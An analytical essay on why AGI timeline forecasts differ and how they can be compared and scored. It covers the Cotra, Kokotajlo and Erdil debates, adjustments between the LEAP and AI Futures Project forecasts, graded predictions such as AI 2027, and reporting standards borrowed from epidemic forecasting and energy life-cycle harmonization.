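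By the time of the dialogue, Cotra had accepted this reasoning, yet her median was nine years later than Kokotajlo's. She expected developers to need larger models and more tinkering than he did, because models were poor at learning from examples in a prompt and easy to trick. She had also been surprised by how slowly useful products appeared. Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would take the fastest route, but thought this meant a delay of only a few years. They also disagreed about whether the milestone would arrive while developers could still scale up simply by buying more of the available chips. Habryka judged that the disagreements over products and chips probably explained some of the gap, but not most of it.

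Erdil's 40 years came from somewhere else. Erdil gave a 50% chance that Davidson's model would turn out to have captured all or most of what mattered, and would have roughly agreed with Cotra's date if sure that it had. So Erdil's forecast was a mixture:

P(by t) = 0.5 × P(by t | model right) + 0.5 × P(by t | model wrong)

For the median to fall at 40 years, the two conditional probabilities at that point have to add up to 100%. If Cotra's curve had reached 85% by then, Erdil's probability in the other case would be 15%. Erdil saw no other clear path to the milestone if scaling up compute didn't lead there.

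If Erdil and Cotra both gave forecasts conditional on the model being right, nearly all of the 27-year gap between them would therefore disappear. But those forecasts would leave out their disagreement about whether the model is right, much as assuming there will be no technical plateau leaves out disagreement about whether one will happen.

All three said they would move to earlier dates if AI got much better at transfer learning, such as mastering one kind of video game and then quickly picking up another. Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected that within a few years. This was a main reason Erdil doubted that AI would speed up the economy or its own development much. Cotra thought developers could get around this weakness by training AI directly on AI research. So Cotra and Erdil could agree about a measurable ability and still forecast different dates.

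### Above 50% against about 20%

Kokotajlo and Erdil met again in November 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040. The 13-year gap is a poor measure of their disagreement because superintelligence is a level of ability, while full automation, which Patel leaves undefined, sounds like a state of the economy.

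Patel also gave Erdil's and Kokotajlo's answers to the same question, the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's answer was around 20% and Kokotajlo's was above 50%. Converted to odds, these are about 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, a difference of at least a factor of four.

Erdil traced most of this to the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil put the chance of it at 10% to 20% "over the next three years" and thought the evidence was too thin to justify a higher estimate. That window ends in November 2029, almost a year after the one in Patel's summary, so the question isn't quite the same even within one episode.

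It is unclear from the debate whether Erdil's and Kokotajlo's medians would be closer together than their headline dates if both dated the same event. If the yearly chance of an explosion stays constant, Erdil's estimate of 20% before 2029 implies a median of mid-2033, four or five years after Kokotajlo's. Erdil's lower estimate, 10% in three years, implies a median of 2046.

Erdil and Kokotajlo seem to be closer than in 2023. Erdil's 2023 estimate of 40 years put the automation of remote jobs in 2063. If full automation includes all remote work, he now expects remote jobs to be automated by 2040 at the latest, at least 23 years earlier. An earlier Patel interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Kokotajlo's date has moved much less. The AI Futures Project lists his 2023 answer as an AGI median of 2027. That conversion is defensible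 because the project's test for TED-AI (AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) is automating 95% of remote jobs.

"Superintelligence in 2027" is a loose label for Kokotajlo's forecast. In the debate he said that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. The label leaves out the step from automated research to superintelligence, which is where he and Erdil differ most.

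### Colleagues with the same data

*Disagreements on AGI Timelines* (March 2025) compares when Erdil and Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil allowed for either American or world growth, so the event wasn't fully settled, but that can hardly explain a 20-year gap. Some of the gap may come from differing views about the economy more than about AI. Barnett said that even a cheap system as good as people at everything might not push growth above 30%.

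The AI Futures Project allows a stricter comparison because its forecasters run the same model on the same milestones. In April 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was two years later than Kokotajlo's, and their medians for TED-AI were about four years apart. The forecasters give the model different inputs, some of which nobody has measured well. In August, one input was how quickly AI systems improve at research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo set it to 3, Brendan Halstead to 2.69 and Lifland to 2.3.

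A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's TED-AI date was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that the difference had stayed about the same and found this somewhat concerning.

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic brought Lifland and colleagues much closer on one milestone, and all of them forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Restricting their model to runs that matched METR's estimate for November gave a median of February 2027, extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The authors, milestone and evidence were the same, so the choice of method alone produced a spread of about 16 months.

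They agreed much less about TED-AI. The probabilities they gave for its arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, a factor of 3.4 in odds. That is nearly as large as the smallest gap consistent with Patel's figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil, even though the members of this group work together and share a model.

### From LEAP's 2050 to the AI Futures Project's 2027

Most published forecasts answer different questions, so a reader has to adjust them before comparing them. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP expert panel puts AGI at 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives a range of probabilities for TED-AI before 2028, with 50% in the middle. If we treat the end of 2027 as the Project's median, the gap is about 22 years. The adjustments below convert both forecasts to unconditional forecasts of LEAP's AGI. Several adjustments need numbers that neither group published, so their sizes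 are illustrative, but their directions are mostly clear.

Matching the forecasts on ability widens the gap between them. LEAP's AGI has a lower bar than TED-AI, but the LEAP panel gives the later date. The AI Futures Project would expect AI to clear LEAP's bar before reaching TED-AI. It expects progress to be very fast by then, so suppose AI clears LEAP's bar three months earlier. However, LEAP requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, including those that people do in person. A single profession that AI struggles with could therefore delay LEAP's AGI without affecting the test for TED-AI, which would make the gap smaller.

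The AI Futures Project's TED-AI only has to exist, while LEAP's AGI must also be on sale below a cost ceiling and be recognized by the panel. Suppose the first such system costs 20 times as much as a person. If the cost falls fourfold a year, the lower limit that Genewein and colleagues calculated for a fixed AI workload, it reaches LEAP's ceiling of five times the human cost in one year. If release and persuading the panel take another year, the AI Futures Project's date moves two years later, closer to LEAP's.

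Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's experts don't, so their date already includes any delay they expect from politics. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone for decades. The unconditional median is then the date when the conditional curve reaches 71% (50% divided by 70%). If a milestone still outstanding after 2027 has a 20% chance of arriving each year, that date is 2.5 years later than the conditional median, which narrows the gap with LEAP. But LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and dropping that assumption widens the gap by moving the date from 2050 to about 2057.

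Both figures describe the middle of a group, so matching the statistic changes little at the median. Comparing the forecasts at another point on the curve matters more. With LEAP's 2100 condition removed and nothing else adjusted, the two medians are 29 years apart, but the dates for a 25% chance, about 2042 and some time in 2027, are only 15 years apart.

The forecasts were made with different information. LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, and Lifland and colleagues published in November. Between those dates METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and many people revised their forecasts, as *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) recounts. LEAP's experts may have done so too, but nobody can adjust their answers without asking them again. LEAP's survey can instead be compared with the AI Futures Project's spring forecasts, which came before METR's report.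 After their April update, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were about mid-2029 and mid-2033, with a midpoint in mid-2031. A forecast with a later median is also likely to have a flatter curve. If the yearly chance of TED-AI after the median is 10% instead of 20%, allowing for a slowdown moves the median 5.3 years later instead of 2.5.

| Adjustment, applied in order | LEAP experts | AI Futures Project | Gap in years |
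|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2050 | End of 2027 | 22 |
| Use LEAP's lower ability bar | 2050 | Autumn 2027 | 22 |
| Add LEAP's cost ceiling, release and panel agreement | 2050 | Autumn 2029 | 20 |
| Allow for a deliberate slowdown | 2050 | Early 2032 | 18 |
| Allow for no AGI before 2100 | 2057 | Early 2032 | 25 |
| Use forecasts from spring 2026 | 2057 | Mid-2038 | 18 |

The five adjustments shrink the gap by four years overall, though it widened by three years along the way. The last row also depends on whether the AI Futures Project's spring forecasts already allowed for slowdowns, which the group left unclear. If the April medians did, the extra 5.3 years shouldn't apply, and the final gap is about 24 years. Most of the published gap remains in either case.

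Assuming a higher chance of a slowdown would make the gap much smaller. If that chance is 45%, the November curve has to reach 91%, which takes almost eight years instead of 2.5. But the dates would be closer only because of the predicted political intervention, and the two groups would still disagree about how fast AI would advance without it.

How much of the change each adjustment explains depends on which is made first. The AI Futures Project's date moves by 8.8 years in total between the November forecast with no slowdown and the spring forecast with one. If an analyst allows for the slowdown first, it accounts for 2.5 of those years (28%) and the older information accounts for 6.3. If the analyst switches to the spring forecast first, the older information accounts for 3.5 years and the slowdown for 5.3 (60%). Averaging the two orders gives the slowdown 3.9 years, but the average is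 only a convention for dividing up an effect that the two causes produce together.

### A conversion is also a forecast

Adjusting for ability requires an assumption about how fast research will go between one milestone and the next. Suppose three forecasters agree that getting from LEAP's AGI to TED-AI would take three years of work at today's pace. The first thinks AI that clears the lower bar would make research ten times as fast, so the interval would be about four months. The second expects no speedup and gets three years. The third thinks the remaining skills are unusually hard to teach, so progress would run at half speed, and gets six years. Any standard number of years between the two milestones would assume a particular view of how AI affects AI research, an issue on which Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree.

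A fairer rule is to adjust each forecaster's date by the interval that forecaster expects between the two milestones. In the example above, moving the AI Futures Project's forecast to LEAP's bar shifts it by three months. Moving the LEAP experts' forecast up to TED-AI could add years, because a panel that expects AGI in 2050 may also expect slow progress afterward. The gap would then be larger, even though both comparisons match on ability. Two forecasts can therefore be 18 years apart on one milestone and 21 or more on another, so no single figure measures their disagreement.

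Even people who forecast fast progress disagree about how long it will take to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. In January 2026 the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Lifland and their shared model all had different intervals. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update gave dates close to Lifland's, but earlier for the Automated Coder and later for TED-AI, so the interval was longer. In August the group made the model simulate the training runs that new algorithms require, which lengthened its interval somewhat.

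Halstead's August forecast relied more openly on guesswork. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would shorten long intervals. To compensate, Halstead gave each simulated future a maximum interval drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of the simulated futures also got a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't run in parallel. These limits are a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but they aren't measurements.

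People outside the group question whether one milestone leads to the next at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates usually argue that something else holds back the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI, and METR's findings are not evidence about such bottlenecks. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

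Tadepalli also calls TED-AI "superintelligence", a word the AI Futures Project reserves for AI much better than the best humans. This makes the group's forecast sound stronger than it is. Correcting the term would not answer Tadepalli's main objection, which is about reaching TED-AI itself.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan breaks the path into more steps: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, AI improving itself and an intelligence explosion. He thinks reaching one step doesn't imply reaching the next. He cites programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but releases have sped up only moderately and firms still need engineers. Once AI can do every task that someone can specify, he expects people to keep doing the hard-to-define work between tasks and to remain the bottleneck. Someone who agrees with him can't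 accept any fixed interval between automating tasks and an intelligence explosion.

Software engineering may be a poor guide to AI research, where developers can measure some improvements directly and have strong reasons to remove human bottlenecks. METR's estimate that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup is evidence against the strongest form of Narayanan's argument. But it doesn't show that the speedup will carry over to law or medicine, fields that both LEAP's AGI and TED-AI must cover.

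### How much do definitions explain?

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues attributes only some of the disagreement about AGI to definitions. The cases here strongly support the view that some of it has other causes. Definitions explain none of the 36-year gap in the 2023 dialogue. Barnett and Erdil, who worked for the same organization, were at least 20 years apart on nearly the same question. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the essayist gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" a precise meaning before evaluating it, and still thought it only about 6% likely.

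Matching definitions doesn't always reduce disagreement, because different definitions can also conceal it. LEAP's lower ability bar makes its experts look closer to the AI Futures Project than they are, and only the requirements about price and release make them look further apart. Two of the corrections in the table increase the gap between the dates.

Sarma and colleagues sort the remaining disagreement into three cruxes: whether current approaches can scale to AGI, how quickly AI will spread through society, and how quickly capabilities will rise. Erdil disagreed with Cotra in 2023 mostly about the first, with Barnett partly about the second, and with Kokotajlo in 2026 about the third. One person can therefore be a skeptic for different reasons in different conversations, and evidence on one crux may not bear on the others. The 2026 METR assessment bears mainly on how quickly capabilities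 rise. It brought the AI Futures Project members' forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher together but left a wide range for TED-AI.

These comparisons probably overstate how much forecasters in general still disagree. Moderators and podcasters invite people who disagree, and LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project are near opposite ends of the published range. A gap between probabilities can also matter less than it seems. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in November that 20% and 50% weren't hugely different, and that society needs a serious plan at either figure.

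## Can forecasts made on different terms be scored against what happened?

Scoring a forecast against what happened requires the same four details as comparing two forecasts: the event, the conditions, the date of the information and the statistic. If the forecaster left one out, the scorer has to fill it in already knowing the outcome.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code". He didn't say whose code, or how to count it. Amodei later called the prediction "absolutely true", while Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found it probably false in a straightforward sense. The blog post *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* considered all code, not only Anthropic's. It estimated that AI wrote about 40% of new code and 20% to 25% of the code that goes into production, and called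 the prediction "definitively false". A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei's remarks had been too simple but not far wrong. These verdicts differ mainly because each scorer measured AI's share of a different body of code or checked it on a different date.

### Questions with an agreed answer

Forecasts are easiest to score when the forecasters chose the test in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions. One was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

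| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts 3.7 times as much weight on this subject. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence, because the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models probably caused all four.

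The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across the 38 questions the institute could score, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The LEAP panel's question about the end of 2026 is nearly as easy to score. It asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. If the work-week horizon that Faisal relays for GPT-6 Astra is measured at 50% success, the model's horizon at 80% success is probably four to eight hours, above all three medians.

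The panel's medians were therefore almost certainly too low, but it is harder to establish by how much. METR added much longer tasks in November, so the December figure may not come from the same test as the 1.5 hours that panelists started from. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Who underestimated AI, and by how much?

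In October 2026 Todd scored several groups' forecasts against about 18 months of AI progress. Todd compared each forecast of a benchmark score, a revenue total or a date with the actual result, and judged whether the forecast was too slow or too fast. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, by a small margin.

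The benchmark results support the first part of this ranking. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most panelists expected lower scores. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

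Researchers' forecasts were even further off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

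Todd had to interpret some of the other forecasts. The March 2025 essay included figures for what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. These "weren't formal forecasts", but Todd counted about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever a company leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months, up to three times as long. Todd gave superforecasters no such allowance and measured their errors in percentage points and dollars. The order of the groups is plausible, but the sizes of their errors aren't measured on the same scale.

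How accurate the forecasts look also depends on which questions the scorer picks. Todd notes that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI scored a survey about benchmarks in 2025 and found the median forecasts mostly good, with an error of less than one point on FrontierMath. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The median forecast for the year's best result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded that result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

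Predictions of achievements are also hard to score because someone has to decide when AI first managed each one. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, called this "hard and subjective". It concluded that the researchers had been about right overall.

### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

The AI Futures Project has graded the dated, numerical predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* by speed. A pace of 100% means a quantity is rising as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

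The measures behind this figure varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104% of the predicted pace when the group compared it with a central path from its April 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with the graph it had originally shown readers, which contained an error.

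The overall figure depends on how the group averages these measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. To keep those seven from dominating, the group averaged within categories first and then across them, which made its own scenario look less accurate.

The choice matters because the group also uses the pace to forecast. The scenario has AI automating coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At p times the scenario's pace, that would take 21 / p months.

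| Way of averaging | Pace | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Across categories | 58% to 66% | December 2027 to April 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore give dates up to 11 months apart. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make all of these dates later.

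The grade for uplift, AI's speedup of research, fell for a different reason. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published a trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That trial led the group to lower its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about equal to its old one for early 2025, so uplift seemed to have made almost no progress along the scenario's path.

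Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and later evidence puts the true figures at 1.05 and 1.2. Uplift has only reached the scenario's starting point, so its pace, judged by level, is zero. But it rose by 0.15, three quarters of the 0.2 the scenario forecast. The group lowered the score because the level is behind schedule. In a comment, an AI Futures Project forecaster granted that this "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly, since uplift had grown a good deal during 2025.

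By mid-2026 the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Faster progress explains some of the rise, but the group had also changed what it graded, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and grading public and internal uplift separately. Its least accurate prediction was how much the public would care about AI, and it wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure that.

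A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the authors were too optimistic, because the scenario was their single most likely path and their medians were later. Reaching AGI by 2028, Kokotajlo's median at the time, would take roughly 70% of the scenario's pace, and reaching it by 2031, Lifland's median, would take less than 40%. So far, AI has kept up with the pace that Kokotajlo's median requires and moved about twice as fast as Lifland's requires. This comparison is rough because a median also allows for obstacles that may come later.

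### A proof or a paper?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks in five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each area by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August she scored these forecasts in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the AI models Fable and Sol.

The harder task in mathematics was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra announced that AI had beaten the prediction. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper, so she changed her verdict to ambiguous. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and considers the prediction "beaten in spirit", but she said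 AI writing is so poor that the literal version might not come true by the end of the year.

Other tasks were also hard to judge. Planning a child's birthday party looked easy for AI, but nobody had documented an AI doing it. Fable thought it had probably happened, and Sol thought it hadn't. Cotra leaned toward Sol's view but marked the task as unclear.

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks in 2026, four easier ones and one harder one. By mid-August it had clearly completed two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. The total is five if we also count the mathematics paper, the birthday party and a simple computer game that AI could probably have made. Reaching five in under eight months would mean Cotra had been too cautious, while two would be unremarkable. She estimated that AI was reaching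 the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

### Grading "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026) has unusually explicit grading rules. Every forecast should contain a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The report never edits the wording afterwards, and a year later it records a hit, a partial or a miss with a one-line reason. Of the 69 forecasts graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

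Even with these rules, the authors have to use judgment. In 2025 they predicted that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. They graded this prediction in October 2026, a month before the vote, and could only mark it partially correct. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still lists it among their strongest predictions.

State of AI Report predicted in 2021 that a smaller network would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The network it cited a year later scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the report still records the forecast as a hit. Under its current rules, the forecast would be graded as partial. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, State of AI Report now requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest.

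Lee also points out that of the nine new forecasts, only "AGI 2027" lacks a definition. It has no named event or threshold, and even the deadline is unclear. If the next report comes out in October, as this year's did, the authors will have to grade the forecast with almost three months of 2027 left. They could then define AGI to justify any of the three grades. Another forecast on the list, that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and computing power, is much easier to check.

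The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has made the opposite prediction, that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He also claims there that AI agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", but gives no figure for how often a reliable agent may fail. Unless Benaich and Marcus agree on a definition of AGI first, both could declare themselves right at the end of 2027.

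Someone other than the forecaster can define a forecast's terms before its deadline. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The definition may not match what the forecaster meant, but because it is set in advance, nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

Forecasters can also name a judge to decide the outcome. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but participants had to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. LEAP's AGI question has the same difficulty, since its judge is a majority of the panel.

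### Does a good score carry over to distant dates?

The tournament's results give little support for using short-term scores to choose between long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the scored questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't give noticeably higher or lower risk estimates than the others. The institute didn't test forecasts of AGI dates this way, and accuracy on the scored questions about AI would probably be a better guide to those forecasts than accuracy on the questions about hydrogen prices.

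Questions that are easy to score also tend to involve work that is easy for AI. Cotra chose her tasks partly because she could specify them, and she notes that this makes them "disproportionately easier for AI systems". She therefore doesn't think early successes should automatically raise her probability of more extreme milestones. Someone who expects AI to struggle with work that is hard to specify could be wrong on most of the benchmark questions and still be right that AGI is decades away.

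## What should a forecast state so that others can compare it?

People who compare or score forecasts repeatedly have to guess at terms that the forecaster could have written down in a few minutes. Epidemiologists have agreed on a list of such terms for their own forecasts. Energy researchers have measured how much disagreement disappears when everyone uses the same assumptions, and AI researchers have started to write standards for reporting test results. Nobody seems to have written a standard for AI capability forecasts, though several groups have proposed parts of one.

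### The epidemic forecasters' checklist

Epidemic forecasts have many of the same problems as AI forecasts. One team might predict the number of new infections two weeks ahead, and another the week infections will peak. Only one might assume that schools will close. A review after the Zika epidemic found that published predictions varied in whether other researchers could reproduce them and in how they handled uncertainty.

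*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a checklist called EPIFORGE 2020. A committee of six drafted 20 items and invited 69 people to judge them. The 46 who took part included people who build epidemic models and people who use the results. In three rounds of email in late 2019, they scored the importance of each item from 1 to 10. The committee kept items that averaged 8 or more, dropped those below 5, and discussed the rest at a meeting in January 2020. This procedure shows what experts consider important, but it doesn't test whether readers make better decisions when forecasters follow the list.

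Several items cover the four things that two forecasts must share before anyone can compare them. Authors should define each outcome they forecast, such as the number of cases two weeks ahead. They should state and justify their assumptions about present and future interventions, so that readers know the conditions the forecast depends on. They should date the forecast and say whether they made it in real time or in retrospect, so that readers know what information the authors had. They should also explain the uncertainty in the results and, ideally, in the abstract.

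Other items would be new to most AI forecasters. Authors have to justify how far ahead they are forecasting, since a method that works for two weeks may be useless for six months. Anyone who gave a date such as 2116 for full automation of labor would therefore have to argue that AI can be forecast 93 years ahead. Authors also have to compare their results with a simple method, such as a seasonal average, where they can. AI forecasters have good reason to do the same, because individual participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend.

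Pollett and colleagues also distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated conditions. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is a projection, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The LEAP panel's 2050 date is closer to a forecast.

A checklist may work for AI forecasts, since Pollett and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved after medical journals began to require checklists for clinical trials and systematic reviews. But journals can refuse papers that lack a completed checklist, whereas many of the most quoted AI forecasts appear in newsletters and on blogs, where forecasters edit their own work and no one else can require one.

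### Agreeing on inputs first, or recomputing later

Climate modeling groups around the world use the same few pathways for future greenhouse gas emissions, which all start from the same record of past emissions. If two groups publish different figures for warming by 2100 under the same pathway, the difference comes from their climate models, not their assumptions about emissions. The pathways have no probabilities attached, so they make conditional forecasts comparable but don't show which condition to expect.

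Researchers can also harmonize estimates after publication, which means recomputing them under one shared set of assumptions. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now called NLR, did this for the greenhouse gases that each way of generating electricity emits over its whole life, from mining and construction to demolition. NREL screened more than 2,100 published studies and adjusted the estimates from those that passed.

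The adjustment is mostly simple arithmetic:

emissions per kWh = lifetime emissions / (capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × years of operation)

Suppose that two studies agree that building, maintaining and scrapping a 2-megawatt wind turbine emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. One uses a capacity factor (average output as a share of maximum output) of 25% and a life of 20 years, which gives 11.4 grams per kWh. The other uses 40% and 25 years, which gives 5.7 grams. This twofold difference comes entirely from the capacity factor and lifetime, so it disappears when both studies use the same values.

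Real studies also differ in ways that this arithmetic can't remove. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Nuclear Electricity Generation* (Warner and Heath, 2012) harmonized 99 estimates for the most common type of nuclear reactor. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Utility-Scale Wind Power* (Dolan and Heath, 2012) did the same for 126 estimates of wind power. The figures below are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh.

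| | Nuclear, as published | Nuclear, harmonized | Wind, as published | Wind, harmonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Width of the middle half of estimates | 23 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| Width of the full range | 220 | 110 | 79 | 42 |

Harmonization cut the full range of estimates by about half for both nuclear and wind power. The range of the middle half shrank by only about a quarter for nuclear and 14% for wind, so harmonization mainly pulled in the extremes. For wind, the capacity factor made the most difference.

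Results varied more for solar plants that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight. Evwind's *Concentrated Solar Power (CSP) Results* reports that variability fell by 69% for plants with trough-shaped mirrors but by only 26% for plants with a central tower. The most useful adjustment for troughs was to the share of the plant's energy that comes from the sun, since some plants also burn fuel. For towers, it was to the plant's lifetime. The two kinds of plant therefore needed different corrections, which could only be identified by trying them.

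NLR's *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization* reports that the medians hardly changed for any technology it evaluated, so a reader who only wanted the typical estimate for wind power didn't need the harmonized figures. A narrower spread also doesn't prove accuracy. If every study had left out the same source of emissions, the harmonized figures would agree more closely and still be too low.

Warner and Heath also looked at how emissions from nuclear power might change as miners turn to poorer uranium ore. Depending on conditions, the median could be anywhere from 9 to 110 grams by 2050. Uncertainty about future ore therefore produces a spread almost as wide as the entire range left among the harmonized studies. Harmonization can make every study assume the same ore, but it doesn't reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about what the ore will be like.

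Harmonization also works only on estimates published with enough detail. Warner and Heath kept 27 of the 274 references they screened. Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Coal-Fired Electricity Generation*, kept 53 of 270 after checking for sound methods, transparency and completeness. *Background and Reflections on the Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization Project* (2012) notes that each of the project's articles took a slightly different approach, which it describes as a sign of flexibility. As a result, the wind and nuclear figures aren't on exactly the same basis.

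Compute-based AI forecasts are similar enough to these studies that someone can replace a growth rate and rerun the model, as John Crox did with Tom Davidson's. Survey answers have no comparable input to replace. This is partly why converting the LEAP and AI Futures Project dates to the same terms required several invented numbers and narrowed the 22-year gap between them by only about four years.

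### Standards for AI test results

Work on reporting AI evaluations is further along. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for AI companies' published reports on dangerous capabilities, starting with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and provided a three-page template.

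Many of the questions in STREAM concern test conditions. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the techniques used to get the model's best performance, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also say what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. OpenAI's report on its o3 model helped prompt the standard. It included a laboratory-protocol test that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret a score on an altered test unless the company documents the changes.

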